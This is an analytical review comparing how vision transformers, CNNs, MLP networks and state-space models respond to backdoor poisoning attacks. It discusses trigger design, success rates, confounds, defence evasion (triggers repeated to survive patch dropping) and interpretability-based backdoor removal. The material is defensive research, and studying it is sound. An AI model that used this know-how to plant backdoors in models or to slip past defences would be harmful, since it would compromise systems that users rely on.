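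Success rates can be much higher when the whole network is fine-tuned. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, fine-tuned all of ViT-Base on ImageNet with 1% of the images poisoned. BadNets reached an ASR of 99.9% and WaNet 96.7%, compared with 69.6% and 41.8% on the frozen network. Some of the increase must come from the larger number of poisoned images, about 12,800 instead of 600, and Liu and colleagues also gave the attacker control of the training. Still, WaNet can clearly exceed 41.8% on a ViT.

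The dependence on d also makes pretraining more important. Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may have had different pretraining recipes, but say their work differs from robustness tests on finished models because training on poisoned data produces an entirely new model. With a frozen backbone, however, only the last layer is new, so any difference in pretraining data or recipe directly affects d and, through it, the ASR.

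### White squares and a faint cartoon

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *You Are Catching My Attention*, compared two ResNets with two sizes of DeiT. They started from the official ImageNet weights and fine-tuned each network for one pass through ImageNet with 10% of the images poisoned. Their local triggers were white squares near the top-left corner. Their distributed trigger was the Hello Kitty picture from the original Blended attack. They mixed it very faintly into the training images (α = 0.02 or 0.04) and more strongly into the test images (α = 0.2). The table gives the ASR in percent.

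| Trigger | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of 16 pixels, aligned with the patches | 91.53 | 94.08 | 96.29 | 96.30 |
| Square of 24 pixels, starting at the corner | 92.74 | 95.53 | 97.10 | 96.64 |
| Square of 32 pixels, aligned with the patches | 93.53 | 95.70 | 97.52 | 98.75 |
| Square of 16 pixels, misaligned | 92.43 | 94.58 | 91.07 | 94.04 |
| Blended, α = 0.02 in training | 94.83 | 94.73 | 21.21 | 21.64 |
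| Blended, α = 0.04 in training | 99.22 | 99.89 | 91.48 | 94.81 |

When the square starts in the corner, DeiT-T's ASR is 4 to 5 points higher than ResNet-18's, and DeiT-S's is 1 to 3 points higher than ResNet-50's. These gaps are in the same direction as those in the frozen-backbone experiment but much smaller, perhaps only because 10% poisoning pushes every network's ASR towards 100%.

The advantage disappears when the square no longer fits the patch grid. Yuan and colleagues moved the 16-pixel square 8 pixels right and 8 down, so that it covered a quarter of each of four patches instead of one whole patch. DeiT-T lost 5.2 points and DeiT-S lost 2.3, while both ResNets gained a little. Each transformer ended up slightly below the ResNet it had previously outscored.

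A likely reason is how a ViT reads an image. If the white square fills a patch, the linear map turns that patch into the same token in every triggered picture, which is easier to learn than a token that varies. If the square fills only a quarter of the patch, the token also depends on the other 192 of its 256 pixels. An attacker who knows the patch size can align the trigger, although random cropping or resizing during training would often undo the alignment. Yuan and colleagues tried only one misaligned position, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

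The most striking results came from the blended trigger at α = 0.02, which is so faint in the training images that even a white part of the cartoon brightens a grey pixel of value 120 by less than 3 levels. The ResNets still learned it, with an ASR of about 95%, while the DeiTs' ASR was about 21%.

The attack lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 69.10% to 58.68% and ResNet-50's from 76.13% to 69.16%, while neither DeiT lost as much as a point. Losses of 7 to 10 points could reveal the attack. They may also mean that the ResNets could not distinguish such faint triggers from clean pictures and had started to assign some clean pictures to the target class. If so, the 95% overstates how well they had learned the trigger.

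Doubling α to 0.04 raised the attack success rates on the DeiTs to 91.48% and 94.81%, so transformers are not immune to blended triggers. In this setup they needed a somewhat stronger pattern than the ResNets did, and training for a single pass through the data left little time to learn a weaker one.

### Why the rankings differ

Both studies use ImageNet, but they have little else in common.

| | Frozen-backbone experiment | Full fine-tuning experiment |
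|---|---|---|
| Transformers | ViT-Base, CaiT | DeiT-T, DeiT-S |
| Weights trained | Last layer | All |
| Passes through the data | 10 | 1 |
| Poisoned images | 600 (0.05%) | About 128,000 (10%) |
| Source of the triggered images | One class | All other classes |
| Distributed trigger | Warping (WaNet) | Faint picture (Blended) |

Their results differ on distributed triggers, but WaNet warps the image, which is very different from blending in a picture, as Blended does. A network could be sensitive to one change and not the other, so the higher WaNet rate of ViT-Base does not contradict the low Blended rate of the DeiTs.

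The poisoning rate alone could reverse a ranking. In the BadNets experiment of Zhu and colleagues, ViT-T and ViT-S, which are the same sizes as Yuan and colleagues' two DeiTs, did not learn the trigger at a poisoning rate of 1% but learned it almost perfectly at 10%. If Yuan and colleagues had poisoned 1% of the images, their transformers might have looked nearly immune to white squares too, though a transformer the size of ViT-B might not have.

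Two experiments are not necessarily comparable even if their poisoning rates are equal. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) showed this on CNNs in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* by keeping the rate at 1% and changing the size of the training set. Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack succeeded about 4% of the time with 100 poisoned images among 10,000, and 92% of the time with 500 among 50,000. Trigger size also mattered. The Hidden Trigger attack succeeded in 20% of trials with a trigger three pixels wide and 69% with one eight pixels wide.

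Their study also shows how much CNNs differ from one another. The 69% was for a variant of AlexNet, an early CNN, and the same attack succeeded only 18% of the time on ResNet-18. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the AlexNet but added random flips and crops to its pretraining, the rate fell even further, to 11%. They saw similar variation with Witches' Brew, a triggerless poisoning attack that aims to make the model misclassify one particular image. It succeeded on 45% of attempts against ResNet-18, 25% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG11. The range among these CNNs is more than twice the difference between the average ASRs of ViT-Base and ResNet50 in the frozen-backbone experiment.

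Some CNNs, such as ResNets and ConvNeXt, have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that a signal can bypass the layer. VGG networks do not have them. Wu and colleagues found that neurons in VGG-19 often responded less selectively to triggers that vary from image to image, and they suggest that residual connections amplify the backdoor's signal as it passes through the network. They call this explanation preliminary, but it would fit the very low WaNet rate of VGG16 on a frozen backbone (12.8%). Transformers also have residual connections, so comparing a ViT with a VGG does not isolate the effect of attention.

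Researchers studying adversarial examples had already run into the problem of unequal training. Early studies reported that transformers resisted adversarial examples better than CNNs. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues objected that some of these studies had compared ResNet-50 with a ViT more than three times its size, or had trained the two kinds of network differently. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which is similar in size and clean accuracy.

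In one test, Bai and colleagues pasted small textured pieces onto the images. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the attacked images correctly and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But the training recipe for DeiT-S included strong data augmentation, such as CutMix, which cuts a piece out of one training image and pastes it into another. When they trained ResNet-50 with two of the same augmentations, its accuracy rose to 52.4%, above the transformer's. In another test, on adversarially trained models, ResNet-50 caught up with DeiT-S once they replaced its activation function with the one transformers use.

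DeiT-S still did better on corrupted or stylised pictures, an advantage that Bai and colleagues attribute to its architecture. They also found that training both networks with identical settings can be unfair. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the optimiser normally used for transformers, and DeiT-S did markedly worse with the usual training recipe for CNNs. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned all their networks for one pass over the data at the same learning rate, which may not have suited the ResNets and the DeiTs equally well.

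Pretraining can affect backdoors too. *BadRes* (2022) tested several attacks on a plain ViT and on two related models pretrained in other ways. It reports that pasted triggers worked less well on BEiT, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and suggests that this practice teaches the network to cope with a covered patch. Both pasted and blended triggers were also less effective on DeiT, which learns partly by imitating another network. If this finding is right, Yuan and colleagues' DeiTs may have resisted the faint cartoon partly because of how they were trained.

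Patch size, a factor CNNs do not have, may also affect how easy a transformer is to backdoor. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) reports that ViT-L-14 resists optimised triggers better than ViT-B-32 and suggests that small patches help, because it is hard to fit a strong trigger into 14 by 14 pixels. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has over five times the area. The two models also differ in size, so patch size may not fully explain the result.

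### Newer comparisons

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of attacks on ResNet18, VGG16 and ViT-Small. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, in percent. BppAttack reduces the number of colours in the image, Adap-Blend is a version of Blended designed to keep poisoned images from standing out inside the network, and Grond is a clean-label attack.

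| | ResNet18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without a backdoor | 94.7 | 93.5 | 80.6 |
| ASR of BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ASR of Blended | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| ASR of WaNet | 98.5 | 99.4 | 22.1 |
| ASR of BppAttack | 99.8 | 59.5 | 3.5 |
| ASR of Adap-Blend | 53.9 | 64.6 | 83.5 |
| ASR of Grond | 92.9 | 85.0 | 100 |

The transformer is the most resistant of the three to WaNet and BppAttack and the most vulnerable to Adap-Blend and Grond. The Adap-Blend result is hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' result for a faint cartoon trigger, since Adap-Blend also uses a weaker pattern in training than in testing. The ranking may change with the poisoning rate, though. When Tajalli and colleagues lowered the rate for Adap-Blend from 5% to 0.3%, the ASR on ResNet18 rose to 87.9%.

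The low WaNet figure is probably due more to the model's low clean accuracy than to self-attention. The ViT-Small classified only 80.6% of clean images correctly, whereas Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/16 reached 96.6% on the same dataset. Liu and colleagues measured a WaNet ASR of 99.8% on a pretrained ViT-Base with 98% clean accuracy, and Doan and colleagues had found nearly the same. A network that has not learned to recognise objects well may also fail to detect a slight bend in their outlines, while a white square remains easy to learn.

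Swin, which uses windowed attention, shows a similar pattern in *BAN* (2024). On CIFAR-10, its ASR was 97.4% for BadNets and 100% for Blended, but 63.7% for BppAttack and 31.0% for WaNet. Its clean accuracy was about 86% with the first two attacks and 78 to 79% with the other two, and the training settings also differed. These results therefore don't show whether windowed attention resists warping or the network was undertrained.

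High clean accuracy does not always make a network more vulnerable. In the clean-label experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, ViT had higher clean accuracy than ResNet18 and resisted the attacks better. Comparisons would be fairer between networks with matched clean accuracy, but the effect of clean accuracy varies, so one cannot correct for it afterwards by subtracting a fixed amount.

ConvNeXt is a CNN that borrows many design choices from transformers, so it is a better match for them than an old ResNet. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) compares it with Swin on semantic segmentation of driving scenes, where a model labels every pixel of an image. The small versions of both models were about equally vulnerable. Both process small regions first and combine them gradually, so a local trigger can clearly affect the early layers of either.

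In the same experiments, ViT-B and DeiT learned small local triggers less reliably, the opposite of what Yuan and colleagues saw in image classification. *Poisoning the Pixels* suggests that attention across the whole image dilutes a small trigger's signal. Subramanya and colleagues argue almost the reverse, that attention lets a few tokens dominate. Both explanations are plausible because attention can spread its weight evenly or concentrate it. Neither comparison can show which is right, since both looked only at trained networks.

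ConvNeXt also differs from other CNNs. *Birds look like cars* (2025) studies classifiers that explain their answers by showing typical image parts, and finds ConvNeXt-T considerably easier to attack than ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on two sets of medical images. A study that used ConvNeXt to represent all CNNs could therefore reach a different conclusion about transformers than one that used ResNet-18.

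The design of an attack can also favour one architecture. *IU* (2026) describes an attack that creates its trigger with a pretrained CNN. At the same poisoning rates, its ASR was lower on a ViT than on CNNs, which the paper attributes to the trigger transferring only partly between architectures. The ASR on the ViT still reached 75.4% with 0.62% of the data poisoned, and it might be higher if the attacker created the trigger with a transformer.

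Which architecture is easiest to backdoor can depend on the dataset, even when the attack does not rely on poisoned data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoor that the attacker writes directly into a trained network's weights. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the attack success rate was 95.5% for a ViT, 80.4% for ResNet-18 and 75.5% for a simple CNN. On German traffic signs, the rate was higher for the simple CNN (75.0%) than for the ViT (70.8%).

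Liu and colleagues tested whether a trigger still works in CNNs and ViTs when the attacker moves it. They trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10 with the trigger in one place, then tested the trigger everywhere else. The ASR averaged over all positions was about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. For a ViT fine-tuned on ImageNet with the trigger in the centre, the average was 79.8% when they added the trigger to the pixels of a patch and 99.3% when they replaced the pixels with it.

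Liu and colleagues credit self-attention for the difference, but the two tests used different datasets, and the CNN had only five layers. They say that more advanced CNNs showed very little of the effect on a larger dataset. Not every trigger works when moved in a ViT. On ImageNet, their BadNets trigger had an attack success rate of 99.9% in its original position but an average of 1.2% over all positions. Wu and colleagues found that a trigger can also work in a new position in a CNN. On CIFAR-10, a trigger learned in the top-left corner also worked in the top-right corner, but not at the bottom.

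None of these comparisons changes only the architecture. A more direct test is to replace the attention layers in a single network, retrain it the same way and then poison both versions. Subramanya and colleagues tried this with ViT-Small.

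## Does replacing self-attention make a model safer?

In the frozen-backbone experiment of Subramanya and colleagues, ResMLP, an all-MLP network that mixes image patches in fixed proportions, had an average ASR of 26.0%, compared with 57.6% for ViT-Base. This led them to build a version of ViT-Small with ResMLP's mixing layers in place of self-attention. They trained it and the original from scratch on ImageNet and attacked both in the same way. The version without attention had a lower average ASR (37.4% versus 50.9%) but also lower clean accuracy (72.7% versus 78.2%). Other networks without self-attention have done much worse than ResMLP. MLP-Mixer was the most vulnerable of seven networks in one set of tests, and the state-space model Vim learned a BadNets trigger almost perfectly.

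### ResMLP and the modified ViT-Small

The table gives the results in percent, with ResNet50 for comparison.

| Network | Clean accuracy | BadNets ASR | Hidden Trigger ASR | WaNet ASR | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResMLP | 74.8 | 27.0 | 23.2 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| ResNet50 | 73.9 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 39.8 |
| ViT-Small | 78.2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 27.4 | 50.9 |
| ViT-Small with MLP mixing | 72.7 | 54.4 | 37.4 | 20.4 | 37.4 |

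ResMLP's advantage comes from the two attacks with a local trigger. Against WaNet, VGG16 and ResNet18 were more robust, with ASRs of 12.8% and 26.0%. ResNet18's lead over ResMLP was only 1.8 points, or about nine images out of roughly 500 (ten pairs of classes with 50 validation images each). VGG16's lead is too large to dismiss as a difference of a few images.

The comparison with ResNet50 is more informative than the one with ViT-Base, because ResMLP and ResNet50 are almost equally accurate on clean images. ResMLP's BadNets ASR is still only about half of ResNet50's, so worse object recognition can't explain the difference.

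The modified ViT-Small behaves more like ResNet50 than like ResMLP. Its BadNets ASR is twice ResMLP's, and replacing self-attention closes only a little over half of the gap in average ASR between ViT-Small and ResMLP. Subramanya and colleagues changed nothing else in the ViT, so it kept its class token, position embeddings and usual normalisation layers, none of which ResMLP has. The class token may explain some of the remaining gap. It can come to depend heavily on a few patches, whereas ResMLP averages the final vectors of all 196 patches, so each directly supplies only about 0.5% of the result. Differences in size or training could also matter.

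### Fixed mixing weights

Subramanya and colleagues suggest that attention lets a few tokens dominate the features, and that fixed mixing weights make this difficult. If a ResMLP layer mixed all 196 patches equally, a white square filling one patch would contribute about 0.5% of the mixture. Self-attention can give the square's token a weight of 94% or more. To have the same effect in an equal mixture, the square would have to change its token's vector more than 180 times as much.

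Fixed weights cannot fully explain why ResMLP is far less vulnerable than ResNet50, because a convolution's weights are also fixed after training. But a convolution covers only a small area at a time, so a square that fills the filter's window is the filter's entire input at that position. A mixing layer that spreads its weight over the whole image dilutes the square immediately.

If dominance by a few tokens were the main problem, removing attention should help less against WaNet, which changes nearly every patch. The drop in ASR was indeed smallest for WaNet, at 7.0 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for BadNets and 18.8 for the Hidden Trigger attack. But WaNet's ASR was low to begin with. Relative to the original ASR, the drop was 26% for WaNet, 21% for BadNets and 33% for the Hidden Trigger attack. By this measure, removing attention helped slightly more against WaNet than against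 BadNets, which the explanation does not predict.

The frozen backbone also limits what the experiment can show, because the attention layers never trained on the poisoned data and so could not learn to favour the square. If the square's token dominated, it did so because a clean ViT already gives high scores to conspicuous squares. Training all the weights could make an attention layer favour the trigger even more, but it could also make the per-patch networks of an MLP model turn the square into a very large signal. The protection might therefore shrink or disappear under full fine-tuning.

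### Could lower capacity explain the drop?

The modified ViT-Small probably has less capacity than the original, so it can represent fewer patterns. Each self-attention layer in ViT-Small contains four matrices of 384 by 384 weights, about 590,000 in total. Replacing these with a single mixing matrix for 196 patches and a class token would leave 197 × 197 = 38,809 weights. Over 12 layers, the swap would remove about 6.6 million of the network's 22 million parameters. Subramanya and colleagues say that the robustness may come with a loss of capacity.

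In theory, capacity should affect vulnerability to backdoors. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* defines the "memorization capacity" of a learning problem as the largest number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a classifier can label arbitrarily while still classifying all ordinary data correctly. A backdoor requires a memorization capacity of at least one, because the triggered images form one such group.

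A small linear classifier shows what this means. Suppose each image has three features, the third is always 0 in clean images, and the classifier answers "truck" when

x_1 + x_2 + w x_3 > 0

The weight w has no effect on clean images. If the trigger sets x_3 to 1, a classifier with a w of 10 labels every triggered image with x_1 + x_2 above −10 a "truck". Without the third feature, the classifier has no unused weight, so it cannot learn the trigger without changing its answers on clean images. The same paper proves that limiting the size of the weights can have a similar effect. If the trigger is small compared with the margin between the classes, and there are enough clean and poisoned examples, no classifier within the limit can fit all the examples.

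In most experiments on real networks, a model's capacity affects how vulnerable it is to backdoors. In an earlier study of how triggers and training choices affect backdoors, Abad and colleagues found that image models with more weights were more vulnerable, and *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports the same for models that learn from images and captions. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) describes classifiers that are too simple to learn the backdoor but flexible enough to classify clean images accurately. Such classifiers were harder to find when the poisoning rate was higher or the trigger was more visible.

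None of this settles the case of ViT-Small, because only the last layer learns the backdoor when the backbone is frozen. That layer has 384 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 biases in both versions, so its capacity to fit the poisoned labels is the same. The weaker backbone's lower capacity could matter only indirectly, if that backbone preserved less information about an irrelevant square.

Other results from the same experiment suggest that this indirect effect is small for BadNets. ViT-Small has about a quarter of the parameters of ViT-Base, but its BadNets ASR is almost identical (69.0% against 69.6%). The swap removed a smaller share of the parameters but lowered the BadNets ASR by 14.6 points. Lower clean accuracy doesn't guarantee a lower ASR either. ResNet18 was seven points less accurate than ResNet50 but more vulnerable to both attacks with a local trigger.

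For WaNet, reduced capacity is a more likely explanation for the lower attack success rate (ASR) than the loss of attention. ASR fell from 41.8% on ViT-Base to 27.4% on ViT-Small, a larger drop than replacing attention caused. Removing attention therefore probably makes a pasted square less prominent in a clean network's features, but its effect on warping is unclear. A firmer answer would need either an MLP version large enough to reach 78.2% clean accuracy or an attention-based ViT small enough to score 72.7%.

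### MLP-Mixer does much worse

MLP-Mixer also has no self-attention, but it mixes patches with a small two-layer network instead of a single matrix. Nagaonkar, Tripathi and Mishra (2025) compared it with ResNets, a ViT and several state-space models in *When Visual State Space Model Meets Backdoor Attacks*. They used photographs and recordings from EPIC, a set of kitchen sounds. On the recordings, they made the networks mistake scrubbing for a running tap. The table gives the ASR on these recordings in percent.

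| Network | BadNets | WaNet | ReFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.2 | 63.9 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.7 | 77.1 | 91.7 |
| ViT | 87.1 | 55.8 | 80.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 94.5 | 81.3 | 93.6 |
| VMamba | 70.0 | 50.0 | 60.2 |
| Mamba-in-Mamba | 28.5 | 38.8 | 66.0 |
| EfficientVMamba | 71.0 | 40.0 | 79.4 |

MLP-Mixer was the most vulnerable network in all three tests, and the gap between it and the ViT was 25.5 points with WaNet. Sound recordings are an unusual test for an image model, and the results cover only one pair of classes. However, *BadScan*, which shares all three of these authors, also found MLP-Mixer very vulnerable to BadNets on CIFAR-10 photographs.

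On ImageNet, the all-MLP network MLP-Mixer was safer than ViT against a weaker trigger but not against a stronger one. Nagaonkar and colleagues designed a trigger based on QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as the product of two simpler ones. The attacker swaps some rows and columns, and more swaps make the trigger stronger. With 80 swaps, MLP-Mixer had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of five networks, at 38.8%, compared with 46.8% for ViT. With 150 swaps, the ASR was 80.8% for MLP-Mixer and 78.8% for ViT.

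ResMLP's robustness therefore doesn't extend to all-MLP networks in general. One reason may be the second layer in MLP-Mixer's mixing network, which lets the response to one patch depend on the contents of the others. The experiments also used different training, datasets and triggers, and neither group tested both networks.

### How a trigger survives a scan

In a state-space model, how long a trigger's influence lasts depends on the memory, also called the hidden state. Because Vim and VMamba compute the step size from each token, this memory doesn't have to fade at a constant rate. A simplified memory that consists of one number shows how this works:

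h_t = e^(−Δ_t) h_(t−1) + (1 − e^(−Δ_t)) x_t

Here h_t is the memory after step t, x_t is the new token, and Δ_t is the step size. A large Δ_t replaces most of the old memory with the new token, while a small one leaves the memory almost unchanged.

If the square's token has a Δ of 3, the memory becomes 95% new token and 5% old content. If each of the next 100 tokens has a Δ of 0.01, e^(−1), or 37%, of the square's contribution remains at the end. If each has a Δ of 0.1, only e^(−10), or less than 0.005%, remains. The actual memory contains many numbers that fade at different rates, so some can retain the square while others follow the rest of the picture.

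Training on poisoned data can increase the step size the model gives the trigger square, or teach the model to store the square in a part of its memory that fades slowly. The square can then influence every later patch within a single layer, whereas a CNN would need many local convolutions. Distance still matters more than in self-attention, where the class token can take information directly from any patch.

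Wu and Zhang (2025), in *BadViM*, argue that this design resists local triggers and is weak against distributed ones. The factor that multiplies the old memory, which they call the forget gate, soon erases a disturbance from a single patch. A trigger that covers the whole image adds to the memory again at every step. If the memory keeps a constant 90% of its content per step, a disturbance of size 1 shrinks to 0.00003 after 100 steps. A disturbance of only 0.05 that recurs at every step builds up to

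0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5

The arithmetic is right for a constant rate of forgetting, but in these models the rate depends on the input. So only an experiment can show whether they forget a small square trigger.

### Vim and MambaOut

Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks*, found that Vim retains it. They compared Vim with MambaOut, a gated CNN made of similar blocks but without the state-space module. Each MambaOut block processes part of its input with a convolution and multiplies the result by another part, the gate, which can pass or suppress the signal. Without the state-space module, information from distant patches has to travel through local convolutions.

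The table gives the ASR on ImageNet for the "tiny" version of each network, marked "-t".

| Trigger | Vim-t | MambaOut-t |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.2% | 35.3% |
| Blended | 86.4% | 73.3% |

Vim-t learned the local trigger better than the distributed one, contrary to the forgetting argument. It was also far more vulnerable than MambaOut-t to BadNets, and somewhat more vulnerable to Blended. Lee and colleagues conclude that the state-space module makes a model easier to backdoor by capturing information from the surrounding patches.

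Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Vim-t for 3 passes through the data and MambaOut-t for 10. More training usually strengthens a backdoor, so this difference is unlikely to explain MambaOut-t's low ASR. But they did not use the same training recipe for both networks, and other settings, such as the learning rate, could raise or lower the ASR.

MambaOut-t also differs from Vim-t in much more than its lack of a state-space module, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the attention swap in ViT-Small. MambaOut-t has roughly four times as many parameters and its own pretrained weights, and it reduces the image's resolution in stages, as many CNNs do. The larger network was more resistant here, so a simple capacity explanation fails.

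An ASR of 35.3% is also surprisingly low for a convolutional network. Doan and colleagues' CNNs nearly all exceeded 90% with BadNets, and Yuan and colleagues' ResNets did so after one pass through ImageNet, so local processing evidently does not stop a CNN from learning a white square as a trigger. The gates in MambaOut might suppress the trigger, or something in the fine-tuning, such as heavy random cropping, might have hidden it. Cropping would also explain why Blended, which covers the whole picture, worked twice as well as BadNets on this network.

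Lee and colleagues also tested DeiT and ResNet18. Across three datasets and a range of attacks, they found visual state-space models about as vulnerable as transformers, so replacing attention with a scan brought no general protection in their experiments. Only gated CNNs, which use neither attention nor a scan, stood out as more robust.

### VMamba and its relatives

Nagaonkar and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about state-space models. They call VMamba the least susceptible of the architectures they compared, and *BadScan* reports the same for ordinary attacks. VMamba differs from Vim in its scanning routes and overall layout, so both results could be right, but the figures for the QR-based trigger suggest another explanation. In this test, the attacker used 100 swapped rows and columns to make the model classify images from three ImageNet classes (warplane, computer and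 bedroom) as speedboats.

| Network | Accuracy of the backdoored model | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| Mamba-in-Mamba | 89.0% | 78.0% |
| EfficientVMamba | 88.7% | 76.2% |
| ViT | 75.0% | 71.2% |
| MLP-Mixer | 71.3% | 60.0% |
| VMamba | 68.0% | 58.0% |

VMamba had the lowest ASR but also the lowest accuracy. Mamba-in-Mamba and EfficientVMamba, two other state-space models, were much more accurate and more vulnerable than the ViT. A network that learns its main task poorly may also learn the trigger poorly, as Tajalli and colleagues' ViT-Small probably did.

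The measurements are also too noisy for differences of about ten points between architectures to mean much. For one pair of classes, Nagaonkar and colleagues list a clean ViT's accuracy once for each of three attack strengths, as 77.8%, 73.9% and 85.7%. Attack strength cannot affect a clean model, so these differences of up to 12 points must have other causes. In the same series, VMamba's ASR was 40.0% with 80 swaps, 49.2% with 100 and 40.0% with 150.

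VMamba also had a low ASR in other tests, though. On the kitchen sounds, its ASR was 6 to 20 points lower than the ViT's against BadNets, WaNet and ReFool, and its accuracy with the BadNets backdoor was only five points lower. Nagaonkar and colleagues' own attack removed the difference in ASR. With 100 swaps, it reached 90 to 96% on all seven networks, including 96% on VMamba.

### Triggers that recur along the scan

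Lee and colleagues found that processing an image's patches before classification, for example by dropping some of them, effectively disrupts ordinary triggers in Vim. They responded with a trigger that repeats in every patch. If a defender randomly drops 20% of the 196 patches, a square trigger that fills one patch disappears a fifth of the time, but about 157 copies of the repeated trigger always remain, spread along the scan's path.

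Wu and Zhang report an ASR of 97.9% for this repeated trigger on Vim-t, 94.1% after PatchDrop and 93.1% after PatchShuffle. On MambaOut-t, the repeated trigger, which covers the image, reached 98.3%, while BadNets, which uses a single square, reached only 35.3%.

Wu and Zhang's own attack, BadViM, should not be confused with *BadVim*, the title of a later version of Lee and colleagues' paper. It assumes that the attacker controls all of training. The trigger is a faint pattern spread over the image, built from the spatial frequencies (coarser or finer ripples of brightness) to which the particular model reacts most strongly. During training, the attacker rewards the model for giving the target label and also pulls its final memory state on triggered images towards the average state for real images of the target class. If that class is "truck", the last layer then receives similar input for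 a triggered cat and a typical truck.

The table compares the two attacks on ImageNet, as Wu and Zhang report them, with clean accuracy in parentheses.

| Network | Repeated trigger | BadViM | No backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.2% (69.7%) | 99.8% (78.2%) | (78.5%) |
| Vim-t | 97.9% (77.1%) | 99.9% (78.6%) | (78.7%) |
| VMamba-t | – | 99.97% (81.2%) | (81.8%) |
| MambaOut-t | 98.3% (78.7%) | 98.9% (82.6%) | (83.5%) |

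BadViM's attack success rate on Vim-t stayed above 98.5% after PatchDrop, PatchShuffle and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Wu and Zhang attribute this to training the memory state and to a trigger that appears in most patches, and they argue that the memory is a central weak point that attention lacks. Their results do not support that last claim, because the attack worked just as well on ResNet-18, which has no such memory, and almost as well on MambaOut-t. They also report no test without the memory-state training, so the trigger and the attacker's control over training may account for the whole effect.

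The comparison with earlier attacks is not quite fair either. Wu and Zhang tested BadViM on 100 ImageNet classes, but the 69.7% accuracy of ResNet-18 with the repeated trigger is typical of that network on all 1,000, so the two results may not be for the same task. For the QR-based attack on ResNet-18, they list an ASR of 68.8%, which is Nagaonkar and colleagues' result with the weakest of three settings; the strongest reached 96.2%. Wu and Zhang also list an ASR of 6 to 8% for *BadScan*, but those figures are the model's accuracy on triggered images, where a low number means the attack succeeded.

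## What happens inside a backdoored transformer when the trigger appears?

Karayalçin and colleagues studied how a backdoored model gets from the trigger to the attacker's label, using the public ViT-B/16 models from BackdoorBench. In each model they looked for a single direction, a consistent shift in the model's internal vectors, that represents the trigger. When they removed that direction from the weights of 33 backdoored models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. They had to know the trigger to find the direction, so their method helps to explain a backdoor but would not help a user who doesn't know the trigger.

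### From the square to the class token

In ViT-B/16, twelve blocks in turn update the 197 tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers. Leaving out normalisation, each block does this:

x ← x + Attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

The MLP is the small network that processes each token separately. Every layer adds its output to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Information that one block adds stays in the stream unless a later block adds its opposite.

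In a ViT trained on the photographs with the white square, the square at first changes only one token. In some later block, the class token's query matches the key of the square's token, and attention copies part of that token's value into the class token. If the square's token gets 22% of the attention and its value has a strength of 5 in some direction, the block adds 1.1 to the class token in that direction. Four such blocks add 4.4. The MLPs can amplify the signal, and the last layer then computes the class scores from the class token and gives "truck" the highest score.

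Attention maps fit this account. *When Attention Betrays* (2026), which studies the vision models that control robots, reports that clean and triggered images produce very similar attention in a ViT's shallow layers, and that the trigger draws attention mainly in the deeper layers. In *BackdoorIDS* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues found that an active trigger, whether local or blended, leaves almost no attention for the rest of the image. When they covered more and more of a triggered image, the model's output vector hardly changed until enough of the trigger was hidden, and then it jumped.

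Attention maps are only suggestive evidence, since a token can receive a large attention weight and still contribute little if its value vector is small. A stronger test is to change the internal vectors directly and see whether the prediction changes.

### Finding the direction

Karayalçin and colleagues ran pairs of images through each model, one clean and one with the trigger added to the same picture. At layer l, they defined the backdoor direction as the average difference between the two:

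r^l = average of (x_t^l − x^l) over all pairs

Here x^l is the model's internal vector for the clean image, and x_t^l is the vector for the triggered one. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each image and keeps the changes the trigger makes every time. The researchers calculated one version from the class token alone and another from all 197 tokens joined end to end.

The simplest way to test the direction is steering: adding r^l to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model processes an image. Suppose the class token has only two numbers, (a, b), and the trigger moves it from (4, 1) to (6, 6) for a cat and from (1, 2) to (5, 5) for a ship. The differences are (2, 5) and (4, 3), so r is their average, (3, 4). Suppose the model classifies an image as a truck when 0.6a + 0.8b exceeds 5. The clean cat scores 3.2 and the triggered cat scores 8.4.

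Adding r to a clean bird at (3, 1) moves it to (6, 5) and raises its score from 2.6 to 7.6, so the model calls it a truck even though the picture contains no square. Subtracting r from the triggered cat gives (3, 2), which scores 3.4, so the model no longer calls it a truck. Because r is an average, this point differs slightly from the clean cat's (4, 1), and the model might still mistake the cat for something else.

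In the real models, adding the all-token version to clean images made the models assign 93.7% of them to the target class, compared with 67.6% for the class-token version. Subtracting the all-token version from triggered images restored the correct label for 53.8%, and subtracting the class-token version restored it for 21.3%, compared with 2.1% without steering. The class-token version may have restored fewer because the other tokens still contain the trigger, and later attention layers can copy it back into the class token. The researchers did not tune the steering strength or steer at several layers at once, either of which might have improved the results.

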